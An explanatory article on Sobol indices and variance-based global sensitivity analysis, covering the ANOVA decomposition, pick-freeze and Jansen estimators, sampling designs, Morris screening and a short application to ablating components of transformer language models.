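# Sobol indices and global sensitivity analysis as a guide to measuring interactions in neural networks

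## What do Sobol indices measure?

Sensitivity analysis studies how much of the uncertainty in a model's output comes from each uncertain input and how much comes from inputs acting together. The model is usually a simulator, a computer program that takes k numbers nobody knows exactly (such as a reaction rate, the permeability of a rock layer, or next winter's rainfall) and returns an output such as the yield of a reaction or the flow through an aquifer. Sensitivity analysis follows uncertainty analysis, in which an analyst runs the simulator many times, drawing the inputs from their plausible ranges, to see how widely the output varies.

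Prieur (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, uses a simulator of a substance that drifts, spreads and reacts along a line. The output is the energy of the solution at the final time. Prieur let the drift speed, the reaction rate and the diffusion coefficient each vary by 20 per cent either way. Although the three inputs were equally uncertain in relative terms, the diffusion coefficient accounted for 73 per cent of the output's variance, the reaction rate for 25 per cent and the drift speed for about 2 per cent. The diffusion coefficient is therefore the input most worth measuring again in the laboratory.

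Those shares are Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol'. There is one for each input alone, each pair of inputs, each triple, and so on.

### Why not just change one input at a time?

Most modellers use a simpler procedure, called a one-at-a-time design. They set every input to its best guess as a baseline, change one input, record the change in the output, and restore that input before changing the next. For k inputs, this needs only k + 1 runs, and each change in the output has an unambiguous cause because only one input changed. As the input changes shrink towards zero, the ratio of output change to input change approaches the partial derivative at the baseline.

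A function small enough to check by hand shows what goes wrong. Let

Y = 3x1 + 2x2 + x1x3

where each x is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others. There are only eight possible runs.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −6 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 6 |

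The top four rows are a one-at-a-time design with all inputs at −1 as the baseline. Raising x1 or x2 increases the output by 4, and raising x3 reduces it by 2. An analyst would report that x1 and x2 matter equally and that x3 pushes the output down. If the baseline is instead the bottom row, where all inputs are at +1, lowering x1 reduces the output by 8, lowering x2 reduces it by 4, and lowering x3 reduces it by 2. The analyst would then report that x1 matters twice as much as x2 and that x3 pushes the output up. The problem is that each report is correct only for its own baseline.

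Changing one input at a time is even worse at predicting the effect of joint changes. From the first baseline, the separate changes for x1 and x3 add up to 4 − 2 = 2, but changing both raises Y by 6, from −4 to 2. The extra 4 is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to. It is called an anchored interaction because it depends on one fixed reference point, and no number of single changes from that point will reveal it. If the inputs could also be 0, an analyst starting from that midpoint would see no effect from changing x3 alone, because x3 is multiplied by x1, which is 0. Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who has long campaigned against changing one input at a time, gives a less abstract example in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016). He describes a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination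 of inputs, which single changes from the centre never reach.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, express the complaint geometrically. If every input is scaled so that its range has length one, the possible combinations fill a cube with sides of length one. A one-at-a-time design starts at the centre and moves at most ½ along one axis, so all its points lie inside the ball that just touches the cube's faces. That ball fills π/6, or 52 per cent, of the cube with three inputs but only about 0.25 per cent with ten, because its radius stays at ½ while the distance from the centre to a corner grows from 0.87 to 1.58. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues restate the argument in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* and point out that even the ball overstates the coverage, since the runs lie only on the axes, a "hypercross" with no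 volume.

The argument shows which regions the runs miss, but not how the simulator behaves there. If the inputs' contributions add, a one-at-a-time sweep recovers everything, including the behavior at the corners. Saltelli and Annoni concede this for the linear case. No practical design fills a ten-dimensional cube either, since even a thousand random points have no volume. But random points vary each input while all the others also change, so joint effects can appear in the data. An analyst with k + 1 runs from one baseline cannot tell whether the simulator is additive, which seems to me the decisive objection.

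*An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) still describes local methods as dominant in practically every discipline. Saltelli and Aleksankina's group reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42 per cent failed to explore the space of inputs properly.

### Splitting a function into its effects

The global alternative is to vary all the inputs together and then take averages. It rests on the functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance), which Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, writes as a sum of effects of growing order:

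f(x) = f0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_12…k(x1, …, xk)

Here f0 is a constant, each f_i depends on one input, each f_ij on a pair, and the last term on all k inputs. The sum has 2^k terms, which is eight for three inputs and 1,024 for ten. Many such splits exist, but if the inputs are independent and the output has finite variance, exactly one satisfies the condition that every term after the constant averages to zero over each of its own inputs.

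The terms come from conditional averages. Write E[Y | x_i] for the average output over all runs in which input i has a particular value. Then

- f0 = E[Y]
- f_i = E[Y | x_i] − f0
- f_ij = E[Y | x_i, x_j] − f_i − f_j − f0

and higher terms follow the same pattern, each one being what remains of a joint average after subtracting everything of lower order.

For the eight runs above, the overall mean is 0. The four runs with x1 = +1 average 3 and the four with x1 = −1 average −3, so f1 = 3x1. The same calculation for x2 gives f2 = 2x2. The runs with x3 = +1 and those with x3 = −1 both average 0, so f3 = 0. For the pair x1 and x3, the two runs with both at +1 average 4. Subtracting the main effect of x1, which is 3, leaves 1. Repeating this for the other three combinations gives f13 = x1x3. All remaining terms are zero.

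The formula for Y is its own ANOVA decomposition only because the inputs are ±1 with equal probability. If they took the values 0 and 1 instead, the product x1x3 would have a nonzero average, and part of it would be counted in the main effects of x1 and x3. An ANOVA interaction is computed by averaging over the distribution of inputs, so it changes when the distribution does.

The zero-average condition has a useful consequence. Multiply any two different terms together and the product averages to zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. In the example 3x1 contributes 9, 2x2 contributes 4 and x1x3 contributes 1, and the total is 14, which is also what one gets by averaging the squares of the eight outputs. (Dependent inputs break this bookkeeping.)

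### The first-order, pair and total-effect indices

Dividing each variance by the total variance gives the Sobol indices. Each index can also be written using conditional averages or variances, which makes its practical meaning clearer.

**First-order index:** S_i = Var(f_i) / Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | x_i]) / Var(Y)

**Pair index:** S_ij = Var(f_ij) / Var(Y) = (Var(E[Y | x_i, x_j]) − Var(E[Y | x_i]) − Var(E[Y | x_j])) / Var(Y)

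**Total-effect index:** T_i = the sum of every index whose set of inputs includes i = E[Var(Y | all inputs except x_i)] / Var(Y)

| Input | S_i | T_i |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 9/14 = 0.643 | 10/14 = 0.714 |
| x2 | 4/14 = 0.286 | 4/14 = 0.286 |
| x3 | 0 | 1/14 = 0.071 |

The only interaction is S13 = 1/14 = 0.071, for the pair x1 and x3.

S_i is the fraction of the variance that learning the true value of input i would remove on average. Learning x1 leaves a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 whatever its value, so it removes 9 of the original 14. Learning x3 also changes the variance, but the average reduction is zero. If x3 is +1, then Y = 4x1 + 2x2 and the variance rises to 20. If x3 is −1, then Y = 2x1 + 2x2 and the variance falls to 8. The average of 20 and 8 is 14, the original variance, so S3 = 0.

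T_i is the share of the variance of Y that remains, on average, when every input except i is known. With x1 and x2 known, x3 still moves Y up or down by 1, which leaves a variance of 1 and gives T3 = 0.071. With x2 and x3 known, the remaining variance is 16 or 4 depending on x3, which averages to 10 and gives T1 = 0.714. The difference between T_i and S_i is the share of variance due to all interactions that involve input i. For x3, this difference equals T3, because x3 has no main effect and influences Y only through interactions.

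Practitioners use S_i for factor prioritisation, to choose which input to determine precisely first. By this measure, x1 ranks first and x3 last. They use T_i for factor fixing, to find inputs that can be set to any convenient value and dropped from the analysis. S3 = 0 therefore does not justify fixing x3.

Sobol′ proved bounds on the error caused by freezing a group of inputs at fixed values, measured as the mean squared error divided by the output's variance. This error is never smaller than the group's total-effect index, and if the values are chosen at random, it is less than three times that index with a probability of at least one half. Freezing x3 at +1 replaces Y by 4x1 + 2x2 and gives an error of 2/14 = 0.143, twice T3. Freezing it at −1 gives the same error. Whether 14 per cent is tolerable depends on the application, but an analyst could not have predicted it from the first-order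 index. A total-effect index of zero, by contrast, means that the input is irrelevant, at least over the distribution the analyst chose.

Ranking inputs by their first-order indices can also mislead when those indices sum to well below 1. Sobol′ gives the example of two inputs that are the amounts of two chemical elements. If the output depends mainly on compounds containing both, S_i and S_j may both be much smaller than S_ij, and the ranking would put the two most important inputs near the bottom. In the running example, the first-order indices sum to 0.929, which leaves only 0.071 of the variance for interactions, so the ranking is unlikely to miss an important input this way.

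Interaction is also easy to confuse with curvature, and a simulator's equations are a poor guide to its indices. Prieur's toy case is Y = X1² + X2, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The function is nonlinear, but S1 = 0.516 and S2 = 0.484 sum to 1 because neither input modifies the other's effect. Even a formula made entirely of products can have mostly first-order variance. Sobol′ computed the indices of a test function that multiplies eight factors, one per input, two of them strongly variable and six weakly. The two strong inputs have first-order indices of 0.329 each and the six weak ones 0.021 each, so about 78 per cent of the variance is first-order. The pair index for the two strong inputs is 0.110, and no three-input index exceeds 0.002.

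The total-effect indices can sum to more than 1, because each interaction is counted once for every input in it. This sum is called the mean dimension, and here it is 1.071. The indices also carry no sign, so replacing x1x3 with −x1x3 leaves every number in the table unchanged, even though the two inputs now offset each other where they used to reinforce each other.

A simulator with k inputs has 2^k − 1 indices, which is too many to report in full when the simulator is large. Analysts usually report the k first-order and k total-effect indices, which they can estimate from simulator runs without working out any of the individual terms.

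### Where the indices came from

Karl Pearson proposed the quantity now written S_i in 1905, as a measure of nonlinear dependence between two variables. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, trace the decomposition to Wassily Hoeffding, who used it in 1948 to study a class of statistical estimators, and to Sobol', who used it in 1969 for numerical integration. Statisticians mostly know it through a 1981 paper by Bradley Efron and Charles Stein.

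Sobol' introduced the indices in 1990 in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, a short Russian paper that appeared in English in 1993. It proved the decomposition theorem and proposed a way to estimate a function's sensitivity to any group of its variables by random sampling. In 2001, Sobol' called the definition of the indices more or less evident and regarded the algorithm as the breakthrough, because it needed only values of the function. Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli first used the total-effect index in 1996.

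### From inputs to components

The inputs can also be parts of a neural network, since the mathematics does not require them to be physical quantities. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, consists largely of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Each of these components adds its output to a running total that later components read. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to an average or to its value on another input. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a gate that multiplies each component's output by 1 or 0, which makes every component a two-valued input, like x1, x2 and x3 above. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and records the change in the model's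 answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of saving a component's output on "The Louvre is in", inserting it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and measuring how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. They write that researchers doing exploratory work typically patch components one at a time. This is a one-at-a-time design with an unmodified run as its baseline, so it can miss joint effects for the same reason as before. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe three attention heads that help GPT-2 small, an early language model, finish a sentence with the right name. Ablating all three shifts the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the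 sum of the separate effects, and the excess is an anchored interaction that single ablations cannot reveal.

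## How are the indices estimated from model runs?

Eight runs are enough to work out every term of Y = 3x1 + 2x2 + x1x3, because each of the three inputs has only two values. Most simulators have continuous inputs, so an analyst has to estimate the terms from a sample of runs, and as inputs are added there are soon too many terms to estimate. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, point out that a model with three inputs has three pair terms but one with ten has 45. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million terms of all orders. Pairing a base sample of n runs with n fresh runs for every term takes 2^k × n runs for k inputs, according to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025). For 20 inputs and n = 1,000, that is about a billion runs. Analysts therefore estimate only the first-order and total-effect indices, which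 show that an input interacts but not which other inputs it interacts with.

Following the definition of a first-order index literally requires a double loop, which fixes x_i, averages many runs over the other inputs, and repeats this for many values of x_i. With a thousand values and a thousand runs for each, a single input takes a million runs. Using fewer runs per value inflates the estimate of the variance due to x_i, because the noise left in each average is counted as part of it. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that this bias equals the variance that x_i does not explain, divided by the number of runs per value. In the example, where S3 = 0, ten runs per value of x3 would add 14/10 = 1.4 to a true variance of zero, giving a first-order index of 0.1 instead of 0.

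### The two-matrix design

The standard method replaces the inner average with a single extra run. Take two runs that share the value of x_i and draw all their other inputs independently. Once x_i is known, the two outputs are independent draws with the same mean, E[Y | x_i], so their product averages to the square of that mean. It follows that

Cov(Y, Y′) = Var(E[Y | x_i]), and therefore S_i = Cov(Y, Y′) / Var(Y).

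This is called the pick-freeze identity because we pick a group of inputs and freeze it while the rest change (*Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, 2025).

For the total-effect index the analyst freezes everything except x_i, redraws x_i alone, and takes half the mean squared change in the output:

T_i = ½ E[(Y − Y′)²] / Var(Y).

The formula has a factor of one half because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. Most authors credit the formula to a 1999 paper by Jansen, but Lo Piano's group, following Sobol', traces it to a 1982 Russian paper by Šaltenis and Dzemyda.

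One set of runs serves both formulas:

1. Draw two independent matrices, A and B, each with N rows and k columns. Every row is a complete setting of the inputs.
2. For each input i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. This gives k hybrid matrices, H1 to Hk.
3. Run the simulator on every row of A, B and the hybrids.
4. Compare A with Hi, where only x_i differs, to estimate T_i. Compare B with Hi, where only x_i is the same, to estimate S_i.

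Here is one row of the design for the example.

| Matrix | x1 | x2 | x3 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| B | −1 | −1 | +1 | −6 |
| H1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| H2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| H3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 6 |

Redrawing x1 as −1 changes the output from 4 to 0. Half the square of that change is 8, so this row adds 8 to the average for x1. In half of all rows, the redraw returns the old value and the row adds 0. In the other half, x1 flips. The output then changes by 4 if x3 is −1, which adds 8, and by 8 if x3 is +1, which adds 32. The average is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 8 + ¼ × 32 = 10, so T1 = 10/14 = 0.714, the value found earlier from the decomposition. For S1, the analyst multiplies the outputs of B and H1. The product is −6 × 0 = 0 in this row and 9 on average. The mean of Y is zero, so there is nothing to subtract and S1 = 9/14.

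The whole design requires N(k + 2) runs, or 12,000 for ten inputs and 1,000 rows. An analyst who wants only the totals can skip the runs on B and needs only N(k + 1). Adding the reverse hybrids, copies of B with one column from A, increases the total to N(2k + 2), or 22,000 runs, and allows every pair index to be estimated. Hi and the reverse hybrid for input j have exactly two columns in common, i and j, so the covariance of their outputs is the variance that the two inputs explain jointly. Subtracting the two main effects leaves the pair term. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of investment models, still lists the versions of this design that Saltelli published in 2002 and 2010 as the most widely used.

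### Small indices and pair indices

Estimating the 45 pair indices as well takes less than double the model runs, but the number of runs is not a measure of the estimates' precision. Even first-order indices are hard to estimate precisely when they are small. In the example, the product of B and H3 averages to zero, as it should, but has a variance of 232 across rows. With 1,000 rows, the estimate of S3 has a standard error of 0.034, and about half of all such estimates are negative. A true share of variance cannot be negative, so the negative estimates reflect ordinary sampling error around a true value of zero.

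Zhang and Chen attribute the weakness to cancellation. The covariance is a mean of products minus a squared mean, and when the index is small, those two numbers are nearly equal. Adding 100 to every output would make both about 10,000, but their difference would stay between 0 and 9.

Taking differences before multiplying greatly reduces the variance of the estimates. Hoyt and Owen list an identity, which Saltelli and Mauntz proposed independently in 2002, that multiplies the output on B by the difference between the outputs on Hi and A. It needs no extra runs, and in the example it cuts the variance of a row's contribution to S3 from 232 to 28. Art Owen's 2013 estimator multiplies two differences, which cuts the variance to 4 but takes four runs for each row and index. Zhang and Chen describe this estimator as particularly effective for indices below about 0.1.

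Jansen's formula avoids this problem because it averages squares, which cannot be negative and are all exactly zero if an input has no effect. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends it for these reasons and because no estimator of its kind has a smaller error in large samples. For x3, each row adds either 0 or 2, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If the total variance of 14 is known, a hundred rows of four runs each therefore estimate T3 with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value.

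The pair index S13 has the same true value as T3, 1/14, but it is harder to estimate. The analyst takes the variance due to x1 and x3 together and subtracts the variance due to each alone, which gives 10 − 9 − 0 = 1. Errors of 5 per cent in the 10 and the 9 can add up to about as much as the difference itself. Multiplying differences (H1 minus A, times the reverse hybrid for x3 minus B) removes some of the noise but leaves a variance of 39 around a mean of 1. A standard error of 10 per cent then requires 3,900 rows of eight runs, or 31,200 runs, compared with 400 for T3. In larger models the individual pair terms are usually even smaller, because the interaction variance is spread over many pairs.

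Another method avoids the subtraction. It takes each row of A as a reference point, changes x1 alone, x3 alone and then both, and computes the anchored interaction. A quarter of the mean square of these interactions is the variance of all terms that contain both inputs, so the pair term is not separated from higher-order terms that include the pair. In the example, this method needs 300 rows for the same precision, but it requires one more run per row for every pair. It also links the two kinds of interaction, because the averaged quantity is computed from anchored interactions at many random reference points.

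### Confidence intervals and convergence

These estimates can scatter so much that an index is hard to use without an interval, which analysts usually compute with the bootstrap. They draw N rows from the design with replacement, keeping all the runs that belong to a row together, and recompute the indices. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. This requires no new simulator runs. With 1,000 rows of the example, the interval would be roughly 0.71 ± 0.06 for T1 and roughly 0.071 ± 0.004 for T3.

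The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of N, so halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many runs. Analysts can check convergence by recomputing the indices as rows are added and seeing whether the estimates, and especially the ranking of the inputs, have stopped changing. When two inputs have overlapping intervals, the analyst should bootstrap the difference between their indices, because both estimates use the same rows of A and their errors tend to be correlated.

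### Is it worth reusing runs?

That dependence is harmless or even helpful in a ranking, but it can hurt when the analyst sums the total-effect indices to get the mean dimension. Hoyt and Owen compared three layouts for estimating that sum, all using Jansen's formula.

| Layout | How it produces pairs that differ in one input | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Draws a fresh pair for every input | 2Nk |
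| Radial | Compares each base point with k others, one per input | N(k + 1) |
| Winding stairs | Changes inputs in turn along one path, without returning to the start | Nk + 1 |

The radial layout compares A with its hybrids. For an additive function, its estimates have the same variance as those of the naive layout but need about half as many model runs. For a product of k independent, normally distributed factors with mean zero, their variance is about 2k/3 times as large. Even after allowing for the smaller number of runs, the radial layout is then only about 3/k as efficient as the naive one. With 30 inputs, it needs about ten times as many runs for the same precision.

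This happens because one extreme output at a base point enters all k squared differences and raises them together. The variance of a sum of k indices includes a covariance for every pair, so even modest covariances can outweigh the saving in runs. Heavy tails make extreme outputs more common. Hoyt and Owen measure heavy tails by the kurtosis of the factors, defined so that a normal variable has kurtosis 0. They prove that for product functions the radial layout never has lower variance than the naive one if every factor has kurtosis of at least −5/16. A fair ±1 coin has kurtosis −2, the lowest possible value, but a two-valued input that takes its rarer value once in a hundred draws has kurtosis of about 95. Winding stairs is less affected because it compares each run with only its two neighbours on the path. Hoyt and Owen prefer to restart the path after every k + 1 runs, which takes N(k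 + 1) runs in total but removes some of the remaining covariances. In their test on an image classifier, this version had lower variance than the radial layout in every comparison.

Lo Piano and colleagues studied the same trade-off for individual indices. They define a design's economy as the number of usable differences per run, and its explorativity as the fraction of input values that are not repeats. Using more than two base matrices improves economy because the hybrids can also be compared with one another. For six inputs and a budget of about 500 runs, two matrices with 64 rows give 384 differences from 448 runs, and 27 per cent of the input values are new. Ten matrices with one row each give 2,700 differences from 550 runs, but only 1.8 per cent of the values are new.

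They tested such designs on seven functions with known indices, repeating each test 50 times. The plain two-matrix design had the smallest errors. Designs with three, four or six matrices mostly failed to match it even with twice the runs, so having seven times as many differences did not make up for taking them all from the same few places. Only an adaptive version helped. After a warm-up, it stopped using runs on inputs whose differences varied little. This cut the error by up to half on two functions with a few dominant inputs but did not help on a third. It also adds a setting that the analyst has to choose.

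### Which formula for the total-effect index?

At least eight formulas estimate T_i from designs of this kind, and papers that introduce one tend to test it on a few functions with a few inputs. In *The battle of total-order sensitivity estimators*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tried to keep their results from depending on such choices by drawing the test conditions at random. For each of 18,432 trials, they drew the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of model runs (10 to 1,000), the input distributions, the sampling method and the measure of success. They also built the test function at random from ten simple curves, including 30 to 50 per cent of the possible pair products and 10 to 30 per cent of the triple products.

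Four formulas ranked the inputs well: Jansen's, one by Razavi and Gupta, one by Janon and Monod with their respective co-authors, and one by Azzini and Rosati. Their median correlation between estimated and true ranks was about 0.9, compared with about 0.35 for three others and about 0.2 for the last, a variant of Owen's method. The top four did well even with 2 to 20 runs per input. When estimating the values of the indices rather than their order, Razavi and Gupta's formula became erratic, but the other three still did better than the rest. In trials where the weaker formulas reversed the true ranking, they often gave negative total indices for a quarter to three quarters of the inputs, and sometimes total indices above 1.

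The Janon–Monod formula and an older one by Homma and Saltelli are algebraically the same, yet in the benchmark Janon–Monod is among the best performers and the older formula among the worst. Homma and Saltelli take the mean and variance of the output from A alone, whereas Janon–Monod pools A with the hybrid. Pooling makes a constant added to every output cancel exactly, but without it the constant multiplies the chance difference between the two sample means. An analyst who uses any product formula should therefore at least centre the outputs first.

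Puy and colleagues had no exact indices for their random functions, so they computed the benchmark's reference values with Jansen's formula, on 2,048 rows. The circularity is probably mild, because the formula is unbiased and the reference used far more runs than any competitor. Jansen's formula also did better in tests against exact values, both by Lo Piano's group and in *A comparison of global sensitivity techniques and sampling method* (Sun, Roberts and colleagues, 2017), which compared it with a formula that Sobol' published in 2007. A more serious limit is that the random functions contain no products of more than three inputs, and Puy and colleagues chose the weights so that a minority of terms would dominate. The ranking may therefore not hold for functions with strong high-order interactions.

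### Where to put the points

The rows of A and B can come from an ordinary random number generator, but random points leave clusters and gaps. Latin hypercube sampling divides each input's range into N slices of equal probability, uses every slice exactly once, and combines the slices of different inputs at random. Quasi-random sequences, the best known of which is also due to Sobol', place each new point to fill the gaps between earlier ones in several dimensions simultaneously. The later columns of these sequences are less evenly spread than the first, so Lo Piano and colleagues give the first k columns to A, whose values the design uses most.

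Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on a product function with 10 and 19 inputs, using 16 to 8,192 rows and repeating each experiment 100 times. Quasi-random points were the most accurate in most cases with about 256 rows or more. Latin hypercubes did best in small samples when interactions made up about 3 per cent of the variance. These advantages shrank once interactions made up more than half the variance, and at about 80 per cent the methods were hard to tell apart.

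That pattern is expected with a Latin hypercube, because spreading the points evenly along each axis removes noise from the single-input terms but little from the terms for combinations of inputs. Zhang and Chen likewise report that Latin hypercubes lower the variance of pick-freeze estimates without changing the rate at which the error falls. Neither kind of sample has independent rows, so the ordinary bootstrap does not strictly apply. Repeating the whole design with several independently randomised samples gives a more reliable error estimate.

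### Using runs that already exist

The methods so far assume that the analyst can choose the inputs of each run. Often the runs already exist, or there are too many inputs to run enough hybrids for each one. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis: a novel generation of mighty estimators based on rank statistics*, Gamboa and colleagues give the example of 99 inputs and a budget of 1,000 runs, which leaves only ten rows for each first-order index.

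The rank-based alternative to pick-freeze needs only an ordinary random sample. The analyst sorts the runs by x_i and multiplies each output by the output of the next run in the order. Neighbours have almost the same x_i and otherwise unrelated inputs, so they form an approximate pick-freeze pair. Sorting the same runs by another input gives that input's index, so all k first-order indices come from one sample. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) derives the large-sample distribution of this estimator, with explicit terms for its bias and variance, so an analyst can compute a confidence interval without resampling.

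A second approach sorts the runs into bins by the value of x_i and averages the output's variance within the bins. This average estimates the variance that remains after learning x_i, and dividing it by the total variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives S_i. For a ±1 input, each value has its own bin, so binning introduces no approximation. For continuous inputs, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* that the usual bins of equal probability can leave a significant bias even in large samples. They also developed a version that processes runs in batches, for models of analog neural-network hardware with more than 10,000 inputs, where the full set of runs may not fit in memory.

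With so many inputs, noise in the estimates of negligible indices is also a problem. Portone and colleagues used a test model with 1,000 inputs, 990 of which have true indices of around 0.0001. The first-order indices estimated from 1,000 runs add up to far more than 1, the most their true values can sum to, and spurious values become hard to tell from real ones. To fix this, they filter out any index too small to distinguish from zero at the given sample size.

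Pair effects can also be estimated in small problems. *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (2026) matches each run with its five nearest neighbours and closely estimates two main effects and one pair effect of a test model from 1,000 ordinary runs.

Total-effect indices are much harder to get this way. Estimating T_i requires runs that agree in every input except x_i, and with ten inputs, even the closest match in the other nine is usually far away. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) describes a nearest-neighbour estimator that converges to the true total as the data grow, but convergence alone does not establish how much data is enough. *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) reports that nearest-neighbour methods achieve the usual square-root rate only for indices that involve up to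 three inputs, while pick-freeze achieves it for any index with hardly any assumptions about the simulator. It also proposes a smoothing method that restores the rate for every order. Portone and colleagues judged that estimating totals from existing data still takes far too many samples in practice, and they estimated only first-order indices. Two-valued inputs allow exact matches, but 1,000 random settings of 20 such inputs cover less than 0.1 per cent of the combinations, and hardly any pairs of settings will differ in only one input.

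## How do engineers and climate modellers cope when each run is expensive?

A simulator with 30 inputs needs 32,000 runs for the two-matrix design with 1,000 rows. At one second per run, that takes about nine hours. Lee, Pringle and colleagues (2013), in *The magnitude and causes of uncertainty in global model simulations*, used GLOMAP, a global model of the fine airborne particles called aerosols, which takes about 1.5 hours on 32 processor cores to simulate one month. They made 252 runs, each covering 15 months. At that length, 32,000 runs would occupy those cores for about 82 years.

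Using the same design with fewer rows does not work well. CCMMF's *Global Sensitivity Analysis Using Sobol Indices* reports a direct analysis of an ecosystem model with only 32 rows, which took 1,440 runs. The estimated first-order indices sum to 1.93 on average, though the true indices cannot sum to more than 1 when inputs are independent. The excess is probably sampling noise added up over about 43 inputs. A dummy input that the model ignores had a median total-effect index of zero, but this is weak reassurance because Jansen's and other difference-based formulas give such an input exactly zero with any number of rows.

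Designs that do not estimate total-effect indices need fewer runs. In *Estimating Sensitivity Indices from Computer Simulator Output*, Svenson, Santner and colleagues describe one by Morris, Moore and McKay that uses n tables of n runs each. Every table contains the same n values of each input, shuffled differently, so each value occurs n times with different values of the other inputs. The spread among the outputs that share a value of an input estimates the variance that remains once that input is known. With 31 inputs and n = 31, the design estimates all the first-order indices in 961 runs. One minus their sum is the share of the output variance due to interactions, but the design does not show which inputs interact.

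Many climate modellers don't have the computing time for even 961 runs. They usually first discard the inputs that hardly affect the output, then fit a fast approximation of the model to a few hundred runs that vary the remaining inputs.

### Screening with elementary effects

The best-known screening method is one that Max Morris published in 1991. It changes one input at a time but does so from many random starting points, which removes the dependence on a single baseline. The analyst scales every input to run from 0 to 1 and allows it only a few levels, for example 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The procedure is then:

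1. Run the simulator at a random point of this grid.
2. Move one input by a fixed step Δ (⅔ with four levels) and run again. The change in the output divided by Δ is that input's elementary effect.
3. Leave the input at its new value, move another, and continue until every input has moved once.
4. Repeat the whole path from new random points, usually 4 to 10 times.

Each path, or trajectory, takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per input. Ten trajectories with 30 inputs take 310 runs.

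For each input, the analyst then computes the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of its effects, and the mean of their absolute values (μ*). In the running example, Y = 3x1 + 2x2 + x1x3, the simplest definition of an effect is the change in Y when an input rises from −1 to +1.

| Input | Possible effects | μ | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 or 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| x2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| x3 | −2 or 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

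x3 looks irrelevant when judged by μ alone, because its positive and negative effects cancel. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli introduced μ* in 2007 to prevent this. Svenson's group explains how to read the mean and the spread together. If both are small, the input has negligible influence. A clearly nonzero mean with a small spread, as for x2, suggests a linear effect that does not depend on the other inputs. A large spread means the effect depends on where the analyst measures it, either because the input interacts with others or because the output is a curved function of that input.

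The method cannot tell whether an elementary effect varies because of curvature or interactions. In Prieur's toy function Y = X1² + X2, the elementary effect of X1 is 2X1 + Δ, which varies even though nothing interacts. Two-valued inputs, such as network components that are either on or off, have no curvature. If both values are equally likely, μ²/4 is exactly the first-order variance and σ²/4 is the variance of all interactions that involve the input. The table gives first-order variances of 9, 4 and 0 and interaction variances of 1, 0 and 1, which match the ANOVA results.

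A few trajectories can still miss an input that matters only under rare conditions. If x_i has an effect in one twentieth of the settings of the other inputs, ten trajectories will show no effect about 60 per cent of the time. The choice of method seems to matter less for ordinary ranking. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) compares common and less common methods on three simulators of differing complexity and reports generally high agreement between their rankings. It describes the choice of input ranges as particularly critical for all the methods. Some modellers run several methods side by side. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied Morris's method and two variance-based methods to 39 parameters of a vegetation model at 13 sites in China.

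### Screening hundreds of inputs

Climate modellers call a set of runs of one model with different parameter values a perturbed parameter ensemble. *One-at-a-Time Parameter Perturbation Ensemble of the Community Land Model* (2025) describes one with 211 parameters and more than 2,000 simulations, under six scenarios for the conditions that drive the model. A small number of parameters explained a large fraction of the variance across the ensemble. Because each run changed only one parameter, that variance contains no interactions. The results can be used to shortlist important parameters, but not to tell whether their effects are additive. Ten Morris trajectories would have given some evidence about additivity in 2,120 runs, but for only one scenario.

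Analysts can save more runs by changing inputs in groups. In sequential bifurcation, the analyst runs the model once with every input at its low setting and once with every input at its high setting. If the outputs differ, the analyst makes a third run with only the first half of the inputs high. Comparing it with the other two gives the joint effect of each half. The analyst discards any half that has no effect and keeps splitting the others until only single inputs are left. If only one of 128 inputs matters, the analyst can find it with seven splits, or 9 runs in total, compared with 129 runs for changing one input at a time. Finding four important inputs, one in each quarter of the list, takes 25 runs.

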